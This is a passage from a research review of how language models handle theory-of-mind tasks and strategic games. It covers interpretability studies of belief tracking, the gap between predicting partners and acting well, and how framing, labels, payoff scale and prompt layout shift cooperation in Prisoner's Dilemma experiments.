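The photograph direction shifted belief answers by 23.2 logits, slightly more than the belief direction did (20.9). Shuffling these directions among the 22 heads almost eliminated the effect. Transfer to photographs and code was weaker, perhaps because the researchers chose the heads for their role in the belief stories.

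### A spurious cue in the experiment

The stories also contained a spurious cue. The right answer was always the first location mentioned when a belief or photograph was out of date, and the second otherwise. The "divergence" heads could therefore have been signalling whether to name the first or second location in the text.

Sahin and colleagues tested this with the programs because they could move the relevant list items by adding unrelated code. Across 144 programs, the heads' outputs were similar when two programs agreed on copy or second name, and depended much less on the queried item's position. In a further set of program pairs, the token that supplied the answer was in the same position in both programs, and patching the heads still had about 90% or more of its usual effect. This is good evidence against the positional explanation for code, but only indirect evidence against it for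 the stories, because nobody has run the same control on them.

In the programs, a copied list can be out of date in one slot and still correct in the others. The heads responded to whether the list was a copy, but did not reliably respond more when the queried slot had changed. If the stories work the same way, the heads would be detecting that Alice is no longer observing events, rather than that she is wrong about the truck. That would be closer to the first step of the perceptual access rule than to a representation of what Alice believes.

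The divergence signal affects the answer partly by changing which part of the story the answer heads draw on, but at the strength tested it seldom changes the answer. In a separate experiment, the researchers took the average difference in the model's state between false-belief and true-belief stories and added it just before the last layers. On true-belief stories, the answer heads then gave more weight to the truck's old location than to its current one, but the model named the old location in only 31% of these stories. Subtracting the difference on false-belief stories made the model name the current location in only 5%.

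These results are strong evidence against the model merely recalling the Sally-Anne plot, because a memorised plot wouldn't help it answer a question about a Python list. They don't rule out a template abstract enough to cover beliefs, photographs and lists, but such a template is hard to distinguish from a general method.

### How models keep track of who believes what

Other studies examine earlier steps in the computation. Zhu and others reported in 2024 that a simple classifier could identify different characters' beliefs from a model's internal activity, and that altering this activity substantially changed the model's theory-of-mind scores. The second finding matters more because a classifier can detect information that the model doesn't use, just as Hans's questioners gave off many signals that the horse ignored.

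Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced how a model gets from a story to an answer, mainly in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Suppose Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The model appears to proceed in four steps.

1. It tags each character, container and drink as first or second in the story.
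2. It stores the tags for Bob and the bottle with the word "beer", and the tags for Carla and the cup with "coffee".
3. When a question asks what Carla believes the cup contains, it matches the tags for Carla and the cup to the stored ones and retrieves another tag, "second drink".
4. It uses that tag to retrieve the word "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues call each retrieval a lookback. To test the last one, they patched in activity from a story with different drinks, where the right answer was "tea", the first drink mentioned. Patching the late layers changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea". Patching the middle layers changed it to "beer", the first drink in the original story, which was not the right answer to either question. The middle layers must therefore hold something like "first drink", which the model turns into a word only later.

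If the story includes a statement that Bob can observe Carla, the model makes another tag for that statement and later uses the tag to retrieve information about Carla. The Sally-Anne task depends on this link between seeing and knowing. But these stories state who can observe whom, whereas GPT-4 had difficulty working out what a character could see when containers were transparent. Prakash and colleagues also analysed only stories for which the model answered correctly, so their account explains only its successes.

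Sahin and colleagues suggest that the two mechanisms could work together. The divergence signal would determine whether the model retrieves the old value or the current one, and a lookback would then retrieve that value. No experiment has tested the combination.

In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) also found that models use some of the same machinery for beliefs as for other contexts, such as paintings and the past. Their test sentences said, for example, that a cup is blue in reality but green in a painting, in Alice's belief, or yesterday. In three models with about three billion parameters each, they trained a small set of directions to control which colour the model gave for one kind of context, then applied it unchanged to the others. On a scale where 0 is a random set of directions and 1 is full control, control over the other contexts averaged 0.73,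 0.89 and 0.71 in the three models. The experiments concern how models store beliefs rather than how they infer them, since the sentences state what Alice believes.

By contrast, *Mechanist* (2026) reports distinct "belief heads" in the Pythia family of models, and confirms their role by disabling them. This finding doesn't by itself show that the heads are specific to beliefs, because Sahin and colleagues' 22 heads would also have looked like belief heads if nobody had tested them on photographs and code.

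### Whether a general mechanism counts

Psychologists use false photographs for the same purpose when they study people. A photograph taken before the truck moved is out of date in the same way as Alice's belief, so a brain region that responds to both may not be specialised for minds. Sahin and colleagues cite brain-imaging studies in which the right temporoparietal junction responded substantially more to false beliefs than to false photographs, maps or signs. The standard interpretation is that people have machinery specialised for mental states, though some researchers question this.

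If that interpretation is correct, the mechanism found in Qwen differs from an important part of the human one. In the study that Sahin and colleagues cite, activity in the human brain region carried the content of a person's belief, whether the belief was true or false. Qwen's divergence heads instead register that something is out of date, whether it is a belief, a photograph or a list. Someone who thinks a model must compute its answers the way people do, and not only give the same answers, would count this difference against Qwen.

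However, using a general mechanism is not evidence that a model relies on a spurious cue. Solving a false-belief task requires keeping an outdated version of events apart from the current one, and learning this separately for beliefs and photographs would be wasteful. Unlike the posture Hans relied on, which had nothing to do with sums, the difference between the two versions determines the right answer to a false-belief question.

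The better objection is that divergence from reality is only a small part of what a belief involves. People also revise their beliefs when told something, draw conclusions from them and act on them in light of what they want, none of which applies to photographs. If the same heads process both, a correct answer about Alice is good evidence that the model can handle outdated records, but much weaker evidence that it understands people.

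The model may also have belief-specific mechanisms that the study missed. Sahin and colleagues patched heads only at the last token, after the model had processed the whole story and the question. By then it must have inferred that Alice missed the move because she had driven on, or that the photograph was taken too early to show it. Those inferences rely on different knowledge, and only the first is about a mind. Reliable effects appeared in 49 heads for beliefs and 19 for photographs, although the threshold was higher for photographs.

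The study covers two mid-sized models and simple stories from three templates, about the truck, a friend's dyed hair and a library book. The researchers steered only Qwen. They did not test nested beliefs, beliefs that change more than once, or the varied plots that ExploreToM generates.

Altered stories would be a useful next test, since models that pass the standard version often fail them. In one, the bag is transparent, so Sam can see the popcorn, but a model may still answer "chocolate". The error would be in working out what she knows if the divergence signal appeared, and in retrieving the answer if it didn't.

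## Predicting a partner and adapting to one

In a false-belief test, the model answers a question about a story but never has to act on its answer. People mostly work out what others think to decide what to do themselves. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that most tests of language models measure only literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what another agent will do, rather than functional theory of mind, the ability to respond well to what that agent does. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, treats the difference as a "knowing-doing gap".

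Asking people to predict what a partner will do tests them reasonably well, because someone who expects a partner to do something normally takes it into account when acting. Riemer and colleagues say we can't assume that a language model does the same.

### Always rock

Models played 100 rounds of Rock, Paper, Scissors against a program that made the same move every time. A win earned 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1.

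If the program always plays rock, a player who always plays paper earns 100 points. The models soon predicted rock almost every time, but several kept choosing rock, paper and scissors about equally often, which earns 0 points on average.

Riemer and colleagues measured literal theory of mind by the share of the partner's moves that a model predicted. For functional theory of mind they used regret, the reward a model misses by not playing as well as possible:

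Δ = Σ (r*ₜ − rₜ)

Here r*ₜ is the best possible player's reward in round t, and rₜ is the model's. They also calculated the regret of an imaginary player who always makes the best reply to the model's predictions.

| Player | Moves predicted correctly | Regret per round if it had acted on its predictions | Actual regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.039 | 0.083 |
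| Llama-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.048 | 0.971 |
| Llama-2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.119 | 0.857 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.050 | 0.542 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 32B version | 63.7% | 0.544 | 0.074 |

Over 100 rounds, Mixtral missed about 54 points. A player acting on Mixtral's predictions would have missed 5.

Choosing the three moves equally often is the game's Nash equilibrium, meaning neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. A researcher who recorded only how often a model made each move might therefore mistake the model for an expert. Riemer and colleagues argue that equilibrium play protects against the worst possible partner, but that a model deployed with real people should adapt to its actual partner.

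The high prediction scores may partly result from a spurious cue. After a long list of rounds in which the partner played rock, "rock" is the most likely next word. A program that repeats the partner's last move would be right in at least 99 rounds out of 100. When Mixtral had to give its prediction in a question-and-answer format, its accuracy fell to 59.6%. When it had to reason step by step first, its accuracy fell to 33.5%, about what random guessing would achieve.

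Asking the model to predict the partner's next move points it to the fact that matters, and the answer is already in the partner's record. When asked for its own move instead, the model gets neither kind of help. To choose paper, it has to work out for itself that the partner's next move matters, and then name a move the partner has never played.

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, showed the opposite pattern. It played slightly better than the simple learner but correctly predicted only 63.7% of moves. It could hardly have won so often without responding to the partner's habit, so the prediction questions underestimated its ability here. It did less well against some partners whose moves depended on its own. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against a tit-for-tat partner, which copies the other player's last move, it predicted 88.9% of moves, but its regret was 4.789 per round, compared with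 0.248 for the simple learner.

### What Mary knows and what she will do

A similar gap can appear before a model has to act. For *SimpleToM*, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) wrote 1,147 two-sentence stories with the help of language models. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The first question is whether Mary is likely to know about the mould, and the second is whether she will pay or report it. For the third, the model is told that she paid and has to judge whether that was reasonable.

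| Model | What she knows | What she will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

Every question has two options, so guessing would score 50%. GPT-4o scored 15.3%, so it usually classified Mary's purchase as unreasonable, which would be correct if she knew about the mould.

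However, the character never knows the hidden fact, so the right answer to the first question is always "no" and the right answer to the third is always that the action was reasonable. A program that answered "no" to both would score 100% on the first and 0% on the third, so some of the drop between them could come from a bias toward negative answers. Fixed answers would also explain how small fine-tuned models reached 100% on both. The second question is better evidence because its options are two specific actions. Researchers could rule out these explanations by adding matched stories in which Mary has already looked inside the can.

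Gu and colleagues also reminded models of their own answer to the first question. This raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score for predicting what the character would do from 67.0% to 96.9%, and GPT-4o's from 49.5% to 82.8%. Telling the models to think step by step raised the scores only to 77.2% and 62.8%. The models evidently could work out how ignorance affects behaviour, but often didn't consider what the character knew unless the prompt mentioned it.

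One of GPT-4o's step-by-step answers shows the omission. Emily has hidden a venomous snake in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control. The answer described what the neighbour would do "upon knowing or suspecting" that there was a snake inside, but didn't address how the neighbour could know.

Predicting what Mary will do still counts as literal theory of mind under Riemer and colleagues' definition, since the model doesn't have to interact with her. A model can therefore fail to account for a person's belief either when it predicts that person's behaviour or when it chooses its own.

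### Whether the answers fit one theory

If a model has a single theory of how minds produce behaviour, its answers to different questions should be consistent with each other, even if the theory is wrong. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) tested this in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, using two imaginary worlds.

In the first, Jason stands next to a box, about 50 steps from a basket. Each holds apples, oranges or both. Jason can't see inside, but he has beliefs about the contents and likes at least one of the fruits. GPT-4o had to predict which container he would open for all 243 combinations of beliefs, likes and actual contents. Its predictions matched a rule-based model of human reasoning better than they matched simpler models that ignored beliefs, desires or effort. This is modest evidence, because the rule-based model predicts the box 85% of the time.

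The second world has the same logical structure as the first. The containers become two films, one starting in 5 minutes and one in 90, and the fruits become action and romance. If GPT-4o applied one theory to both worlds, its predictions in one should correlate strongly with its predictions in the other. The correlation was 0.48. When GPT-4o had to infer mental states from actions, the correlation was 0.78 for beliefs and 0.18 for desires.

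A low correlation doesn't prove that GPT-4o lacks a consistent theory. A sensible person might also make different predictions in the two worlds, because waiting an extra 85 minutes is a bigger burden than walking 50 steps. Muchovej and colleagues' last test avoids this problem by checking consistency within each world. Suppose Jason likes only apples and walks to the basket, and GPT-4o infers that he thinks the box holds only oranges. If GPT-4o is then told that Jason believes this, it should predict that he walks to the basket. It failed to do this reliably in both worlds.

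They tested only GPT-4o, in November 2024, so the result doesn't tell us about newer models.

### Beliefs in strategic games

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, looked for where information about an opponent gets lost. They studied three publicly downloadable models in a poker game, a hidden-identity game and repeated games with two actions. In the repeated games, the opponent chose between the actions with fixed probabilities. The researchers trained simple classifiers to estimate those probabilities from each model's internal activity just before it moved.

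In about 95% of the repeated games, the best reply to this estimate would have earned more than the model's own play. That figure includes games where the gain would have been tiny, so the size of the shortfall is more informative. Llama 3.1 70B achieved only 34.4% of the possible improvement over random play, and the best reply to the estimate would have captured 96.2% of the remainder.

The estimate may be little more than a tally of the opponent's past moves, since a classifier trained directly on the game's history did almost as well. The models also earned less than they would have if they had acted on the beliefs they stated when asked.

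Part of the problem was a spurious cue, the letter used to label an action. Models often gave the best reply a probability above 90% when it was action A, but a much lower one when it was action B. When the researchers changed the labels, the preference followed the letter. Such a bias lowers a model's score in a social game but has nothing to do with the other player. In the newer GPT-5.4 mini, the gap between belief and action largely disappeared in games with two actions but returned in games with three.

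### Giving somebody a false belief

In a Sally-Anne story, someone else has already moved the object when the model is asked what a character believes. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) adapted ExploreToM so that the model had to act. It received a list of beliefs for characters to hold and had to bring them about by sending characters in and out of rooms and moving objects. More complex goals involved beliefs about other characters' beliefs, or several beliefs at once. Six models attempted 600 tasks, and 40 people did 15 tasks each. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of the tasks and was the only model to outperform the people.

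Each task had a matched question version, in which the model read a story that produced the same beliefs and answered questions about it. To pass, the model had to get every question right. The table gives the scores for the 440 tasks that included a false belief.

| Model | Answered the questions | Brought about the beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.8% | 79.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7% | 47.5% |
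| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80.9% | 36.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.1% | 33.6% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of these four models on the questions but worst on the task itself. GPT-5's answers were also a poor guide to which individual tasks it would complete. It completed 82% of the tasks whose questions it had answered correctly and 73% of those whose questions it had failed. Slater and colleagues suggest that training models to act as agents may make tasks in that format easier for them. GPT-5 could also keep its own plans simple, whereas the questions required it to follow a story it had not chosen.

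Tests that require a model to act don't rule out shortcuts either. A model can produce many false beliefs by sending a character out of the room before moving the object. It can do this by applying the perceptual access rule, without any concept of belief. Slater and colleagues accept that shortcuts could explain their results. They also found that the models' scores varied more than people's between settings such as a hotel and a wedding reception.

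### Choosing the same word

*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) tested coordination without communication. Two copies of a model, one playing a tailor and the other a surgeon, see the words "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches", and win only if they choose the same one. If each knows the other's role, the natural choice is "stitches", which fits both professions.

In another condition, the tailor knows that the partner is a surgeon, but the surgeon knows nothing about the tailor. Both know who knows what. The surgeon has no reason to think of fabric and should choose "scalpel". The tailor should anticipate this and choose "scalpel" too.

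Fourteen models played 90 games each. In this uneven condition, Gemini 3.1 Pro coordinated on the intended word nearly every time, while most models did so in only 20–30% of games. Two players choosing at random would both pick the intended word in about 6% of games. Most failures happened because the better-informed player chose its own word or the shared one. In some failed games, the written reasoning correctly described what each player knew, but the players still chose different words.

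Gemini 3.1 Pro had an advantage because Rocca and colleagues also used it to write the ten scenarios. The words it associates with a tailor or a surgeon were therefore likely to be the intended ones.

When neither player knew the other's profession, the intended answer was "bicycle", and even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled unless prompted to consider what the other player knew. That answer is debatable, because a tailor might notice that "stitches" connects "fabric" with "scalpel" and reasonably choose it. The study has no human scores to show what people would do.

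### Other reasons for a bad move

A model could understand its partner and still play badly because it plans poorly, misunderstands its goal or hasn't tried enough moves to learn what works. The last explanation is the easiest to rule out in Rock, Paper, Scissors. The simple learner missed only about 8 points in 100 rounds even though it didn't know the payoffs at the start, whereas Mixtral had them in its prompt and missed 54.

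To separate prediction from choice, Riemer and colleagues told Llama 3 70B what its partner was about to do. They also tried stressing that it should maximise its reward. The table shows its regret per round in Rock Paper Scissors, the Prisoner's Dilemma and Battle of the Sexes, where two players want to make the same choice but prefer different options.

| Prompt | Rock, Paper, Scissors | Battle of the Sexes | Prisoner's Dilemma |
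|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question format | 0.444 | 1.391 | 0.996 |
| Partner's next move revealed | 0.238 | 1.343 | 0.839 |
| Move revealed, reward stressed | 0.153 | 0.785 | 0.767 |
| The same, without the payoffs | 0.103 | 0.883 | 0.241 |
| Simple learner, for comparison | 0.083 | 0.211 | 0.086 |

Stressing the reward helped in all three games, so an unclear goal explains part of the problem. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, removing the payoffs cut regret by more than two thirds, which suggests Llama had trouble using all the information in a long prompt.

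Riemer and colleagues emphasise that Llama still did worse than the simple learner when it knew the partner's move. This result also weakens the case that the failure is social. A player who knows that rock is coming has nothing left to work out about the partner, so failing to choose paper shows trouble with the game itself. Because regret increases with every kind of bad choice, these experiments are strong evidence that correct predictions don't guarantee good play, but much weaker evidence that the models failed to understand their partners.

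In *EnactToM*, Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026) controlled for weak planning. They created household tasks for small teams of agents that know different things, can enter different rooms and can send only a few messages. Before accepting a task, they ran it with all private information revealed to every agent, and rejected it if the agents failed. Without this check, 51% of the tasks would have been physically unsolvable even with full information.

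On the hard set of accepted tasks, none of seven models completed any task in all three attempts, though they answered 45.0% of questions about each other's knowledge correctly. Single attempts are a fairer comparison, and in those the models completed about 5% of tasks. However, the program that wrote the hard set worked mostly from examples that models had failed. On the standard set, the average scores for acting and answering were both about 19%, and Gemini Flash completed 42.5% of tasks but answered 27.5% of the questions correctly. The gap between answering questions and completing tasks therefore depends heavily on how researchers select the tasks.

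When everything is revealed, the agents also don't have to decide whom to message, so Juneja and colleagues' control can't distinguish a poor grasp of what a partner knows from poor use of scarce messages. A pair of tasks could do this if both required the same physical actions and allowed the same number of messages, but the partner had already seen where the object is in only one of them. An agent that tracks its partner's knowledge should send the location only in the task where the partner hasn't seen it.

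## The same social dilemma in different words and numbers

Sobotka and colleagues found that models tended to favour whichever action had the letter A. Researchers can look for biases like this in any game by keeping the incentives fixed while changing the story, the names of the actions, the order of the options or the size of the payoffs. If the model's choices change, researchers still have to work out whether the new version gave a good reason to choose differently.

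### One game, four changes

In the Prisoner's Dilemma below, two players each choose Option A or Option B once, for points.

| | The other player chooses A | The other player chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| You choose A | 6 each | You get 0, they get 10 |
| You choose B | You get 10, they get 0 | 2 each |

Option B earns more whatever the other player does, so choosing it is defection, and Option A is cooperation.

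If a researcher swaps the letters A and B, a player who chose A before should now choose B, because the letters carry no information about the points or the other player. Renaming the options "cooperate" and "defect" could affect the choice, because a player may take "cooperate" as a hint that others will choose that option, or that whoever set the task approves of it.

The order of the options shouldn't matter here either. It can matter in a game where players win by choosing the same option, because two people who can't talk may both pick whichever comes first.

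Multiplying every payoff by 0.1 gives 1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0. To a player who cares only about points, this is the same game in different units. But suppose a player also dislikes defecting and would give up as much as 1 point to avoid it. Defecting gains at least 2 points in the original game, so this player defects. In the smaller game, the player would still give up as much as 1 point to avoid defecting, but defecting gains at most 0.4, so the player cooperates.

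Turning the points into penalties makes Option A defection and Option B cooperation, because A now carries a smaller penalty whatever the other player does (6 instead of 10, or 0 instead of 2). Researchers can miss this change. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) described these numbers as gains but counted Option A as defection, which is right only for penalties.

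### GT-HarmBench: stories with and without numbers

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 scenarios based on a public catalogue of AI risks. GPT-5.1 matched the risks to six standard games and wrote the scenarios. It then graded each one for realism and the right incentives, and 84.5% passed. In one of the 490 Prisoner's Dilemmas, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment, while a rival state faces the same choice. The scenario ranks the four outcomes in words, without numbers.

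Each model played both sides and almost never wrote anything suggesting that it recognised a test. Cobben and colleagues counted how often the two choices produced the largest combined payoff (mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma) and how often they formed a Nash equilibrium (mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma). Models reached the largest combined payoff in 61% of all scenarios and in 47% of the Prisoner's Dilemmas, where rates ranged from 2% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 98% for Claude 4.5 Opus.

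The researchers then added the numerical payoffs to the stories for the Prisoner's Dilemma and for Chicken, a game in which each player wants the other to give way but both do very badly if neither does. Across 14 models, this raised equilibrium play by an average of 7.7 percentage points and lowered socially best outcomes by 10.6. Socially best outcomes fell by 15 to 30 points for the GPT-5 family and three other models, but hardly changed for four more and rose for Grok.

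Finally, Cobben and colleagues removed the story and showed only the payoffs, with the actions named "Action A" and "Action B". On average, both players now defected in 91% of the Prisoner's Dilemmas. The table gives some of the results. Its payoffs-only figures are calculated from the changes the paper reports.

| Model | Both cooperate: story | Both cooperate: payoffs only | Both defect: story | Both defect: payoffs only |
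|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98% | 0% | 1% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 8% | 6% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 79% | 29% | 5% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 0% | 21% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 0% | 53% | 100% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 0% | 91% | 100% |

Claude 4.5 Opus went from almost total cooperation to total defection when the stories were removed, but this may have been reasonable, because the stories involve people who aren't players. In one, a psychiatrist running a drug trial can explain the risks fully to patients with mild cognitive problems or rush them into signing. The payoffs cover only the psychiatrist and a colleague at another hospital, so a model that cooperates to protect the patients loses that reason when the story is gone. Behavior in a test with bare payoffs is therefore a poor guide to behavior in a realistic situation, and vice versa.

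Adding numbers to the story is a fairer comparison because the patients are still in it. But the numbers also specify how much better one outcome is than another, which the words leave vague, and they might cue a model to prioritize the points.

Defection in the bare game doesn't always reflect strategic thinking. When the story was removed, the small Llama 3.2 3B went from 4% to 100% mutual defection, but its score on the benchmark's 28 No Conflict scenarios fell from 100% to 0%. In those scenarios, one action is best for both players whatever the other does. The model would get both results by always choosing the same letter, if the cooperative action was always labeled with the other letter. No other model lost more than 4 points on No Conflict, so always choosing the same letter can't explain why the rest defected.

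### When the order of the options is useful

Cobben and colleagues tested the effect of option order in their Coordination game, where players must make matching choices without communicating. With the payoffs shown, 11 models matched about 85% of the time, compared with 50% for random choice. Putting the options in random order lowered the models' match rate by 10.5 points on average. GPT-4o fell from 69% to 52%, roughly chance, while GPT-5.1 fell only from 90% to 87%.

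In one scenario, the players had to adopt the same standard, Alpha or Beta. Claude 4.5 Sonnet reasoned that Alpha comes first in the alphabet and in the story, so the other player would probably choose it too. This is a sensible use of an arbitrary feature. It presumably failed more often under random ordering because the two players could see the options in different orders. When the researchers removed the stories and left only "Action A" and "Action B", the players matched 18 points more often than in the stories without numbers, perhaps because A was an obvious choice for both.

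A preference for one letter or position would distort the score in a Prisoner's Dilemma. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) used four games in which Option A was always the cooperative action and always came first, so a model that simply preferred A would look cooperative in all four. The main experiment did not swap the letters or the order, and the paper lists this as an unresolved question.

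### The same payoffs at ten scales

Changing the scale of the payoffs is a stricter test than changing the story, because standard theory predicts no effect on a player who cares only about the payoffs. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) multiplied the 10, 6, 2, 0 matrix by ten factors from 0.01 to 1,000. Five models played 10,000 ten-round games against copies of themselves, in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic. The prompt described a criminal interrogation and presented the numbers as penalties, so Option B counted as cooperation. It also told each player either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish".

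The last two columns of the table show how many percentage points more a model cooperated when told to be cooperative than when told to be selfish.

| Model | Lowest cooperation at any scale | Highest | Effect of "cooperative", two smallest scales | Effect of "cooperative", other scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% | −22 | +21 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% | −14 | +2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% | −46 | +22 |
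| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% | −91 | −68 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% | −44 | −30 |

When the researchers shuffled the scale labels 2,000 times, they almost never got ranges as wide as the real ones, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The models moved in different directions, so average cooperation across all five varied by only 15 points, much less than Grok's did.

A dislike of defecting could explain some sensitivity to scale, but it would lead models to cooperate more as the numbers shrink. Grok instead mostly defected at the smallest scales and cooperated at ordinary ones, and GPT-5.4 Nano also cooperated more as the penalties grew. Han and colleagues suggest several other explanations, such as that numbers below 1 are rarer in text and that models split them into tokens differently. Most of the change did occur at or below the original scale, but the experiment can't distinguish between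 these explanations. People also respond to stakes, though the effects are usually modest and tend to go in one direction within a game.

The negative numbers in the last column mean that Qwen and Grok cooperated more when told to be selfish, at every scale. Misreading the penalties as gains would produce this pattern, because Option B would then be the selfish choice. The Arabic and Chinese prompts make that mistake more likely by telling players to maximise a reward while listing penalties. No experiment has tested this explanation, but if it is right, much of what the study counts as cooperation by these two models is an attempt to defect.

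Removing the numbers altogether may not help. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) describes a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma that only ranked the outcomes, and reports that the models filled in typical payoffs of their own and reasoned from those.

### The same instructions in a different layout

Social scientists have begun to use groups of language models as stand-ins for human societies, so a model's sensitivity to wording can affect conclusions about people. In May 2026, Ye, Cao and colleagues argued in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* that such conclusions should be no stronger than the robustness checks justify. They define a robustness audit as repeating a simulation with reasonable changes to its design or presentation and reporting which findings still hold.

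The clearest example in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, October 2026) is a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma between two copies of a model. Both copies get the same description of a strategic, competitive player, written as prose, a bulleted list or a table. The paper reports that GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2% of the time with the prose version and 23.0% with the bulleted list. The accompanying table shows the largest effect of each kind of change on cooperation, in percentage points.

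| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout of the player's description | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Wording of the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
| Presentation of past rounds | 6.2 | 2.7 | 13.8 | 1.0 |

(Gemini's last two figures, and the last figures for Claude and DeepSeek, are not statistically reliable.)

The prose version ends with a subordinate clause about "staying competitive", while the bulleted version has a separate command to "Stay strategic and competitive". A careful reader might notice a slight change of emphasis, but it could hardly justify a 75-point drop in cooperation.

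Self-play made the effect much larger. When GPT-5.2 instead played four simple programs, such as one that always cooperates, the same switch from prose to bullets changed its cooperation by 27 points on average. In self-play, both players get the new layout and each responds to the other's moves, so one early defection can lead to many more. But interaction made DeepSeek slightly less sensitive.

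Some of the changes to the game's wording give a model a reason to choose differently. One version presents the choice as whether to "cooperate fairly" or "exploit" the other person, which amounts to moral advice. Another describes cooperating as safer and defecting as riskier. This is wrong in any single round, because a cooperator can get 0 points and a defector always gets at least 1. A model that changes its choice after reading this claim may simply be treating it as true.

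Ye and colleagues also simulated a social network of 100 agents who favour or oppose AI regulation. When the layout of GPT-5.2's character descriptions changed, the model made the same choice between posting, replying, reposting and staying silent 99.7% of the time. But it picked the same target for its replies and reposts only 55.1% of the time, and the resulting network was less divided by opinion.

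Audits can also produce conflicting results. In May, the team found that showing GPT-5.2's agents more posts made the network more divided, and that changing how often agents became active had no reliable effect. In October, the team found a reliable effect from how often agents became active but none from showing them more posts. The October study compared runs in matched pairs, which makes small effects easier to detect, but that doesn't explain why the effect of showing more posts disappeared.

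Ye and colleagues respond to two possible objections, that every research method is sensitive to details and that nobody can test them all. They reply that other fields routinely check for this sensitivity and that the amount of checking should depend on the claim. A simulation used only to suggest a hypothesis needs less checking than one used to recommend a policy. They also distinguish changes that matter to the claim from those that don't. For example, a finding about echo chambers may reasonably depend on who is connected to whom, but it shouldn't depend on whether the agents' descriptions have bullet points.

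### Friends, allies and business rivals

Relationships between the players are harder to classify. In *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (2023), Lorè and Heydari set four games in five contexts, including a meeting of chief executives and a chat between friends, and ran each combination 300 times with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. In the chat between friends, GPT-4 cooperated whatever the game. It justified this by the value of a long-term friendship, even though the prompt ruled out such considerations. In the other contexts, it mostly defected in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken and cooperated in the other two games.

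In *Same Game, Different Story*, Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026) estimate that GPT-4 cooperated in 0% of the Prisoner's Dilemmas between executives and 98.7% of those between friends. They ran no models themselves, but read these rates off Lorè and Heydari's published charts. As a precaution, they also reduced every difference by 30%, a figure they didn't base on any measurement of error. Friendship raised cooperation by 31 points overall after this reduction, or about 44 without it. The direction of the effect is clear, but the narrow statistical ranges don't account for mistakes in reading the charts.

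Their robustness score is 1 if a model's choices are the same in both stories and 0 if they don't overlap at all. Without the 30% reduction, GPT-3.5 scores about 0.95 and GPT-4 about 0.50. But a high score means little if the model also ignores the payoffs, and GPT-3.5 is consistent largely because it seldom cooperates. By the same estimates, it cooperated in only 19% of business games where cooperating was best for it whatever the other player did.

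*Framing the Game* (Robinson and Burden, 2025) used far more varied stories. Llama 3.3 wrote 100 for each combination of topic, real or imaginary world, and relationship between the players. Every model got each story twice, once with the letters swapped, so a preference for one letter couldn't consistently favour cooperation or defection. Such a preference would still pull every average towards 50%, which could make the differences between relationships look smaller than they are. GPT-4o cooperated with allies 72% of the time, with neutral parties 61% and with enemies 44%.

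GPT-4o cooperated 59% of the time overall in both real and imaginary worlds, but only because large differences in particular scenarios cancelled out. Among allies in fifth-century politics, it cooperated 98% of the time in the real-world stories and 37% in the imaginary ones.

These were different sets of stories, though, and the incentives may have differed too. In a published example, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank choose between strict and flexible loans. If both choose strict loans, they achieve "a moderate level of success". If only one does, the other gains a short-term boost to its reputation. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma only if that boost is worth more than the shared success, which the story doesn't establish.

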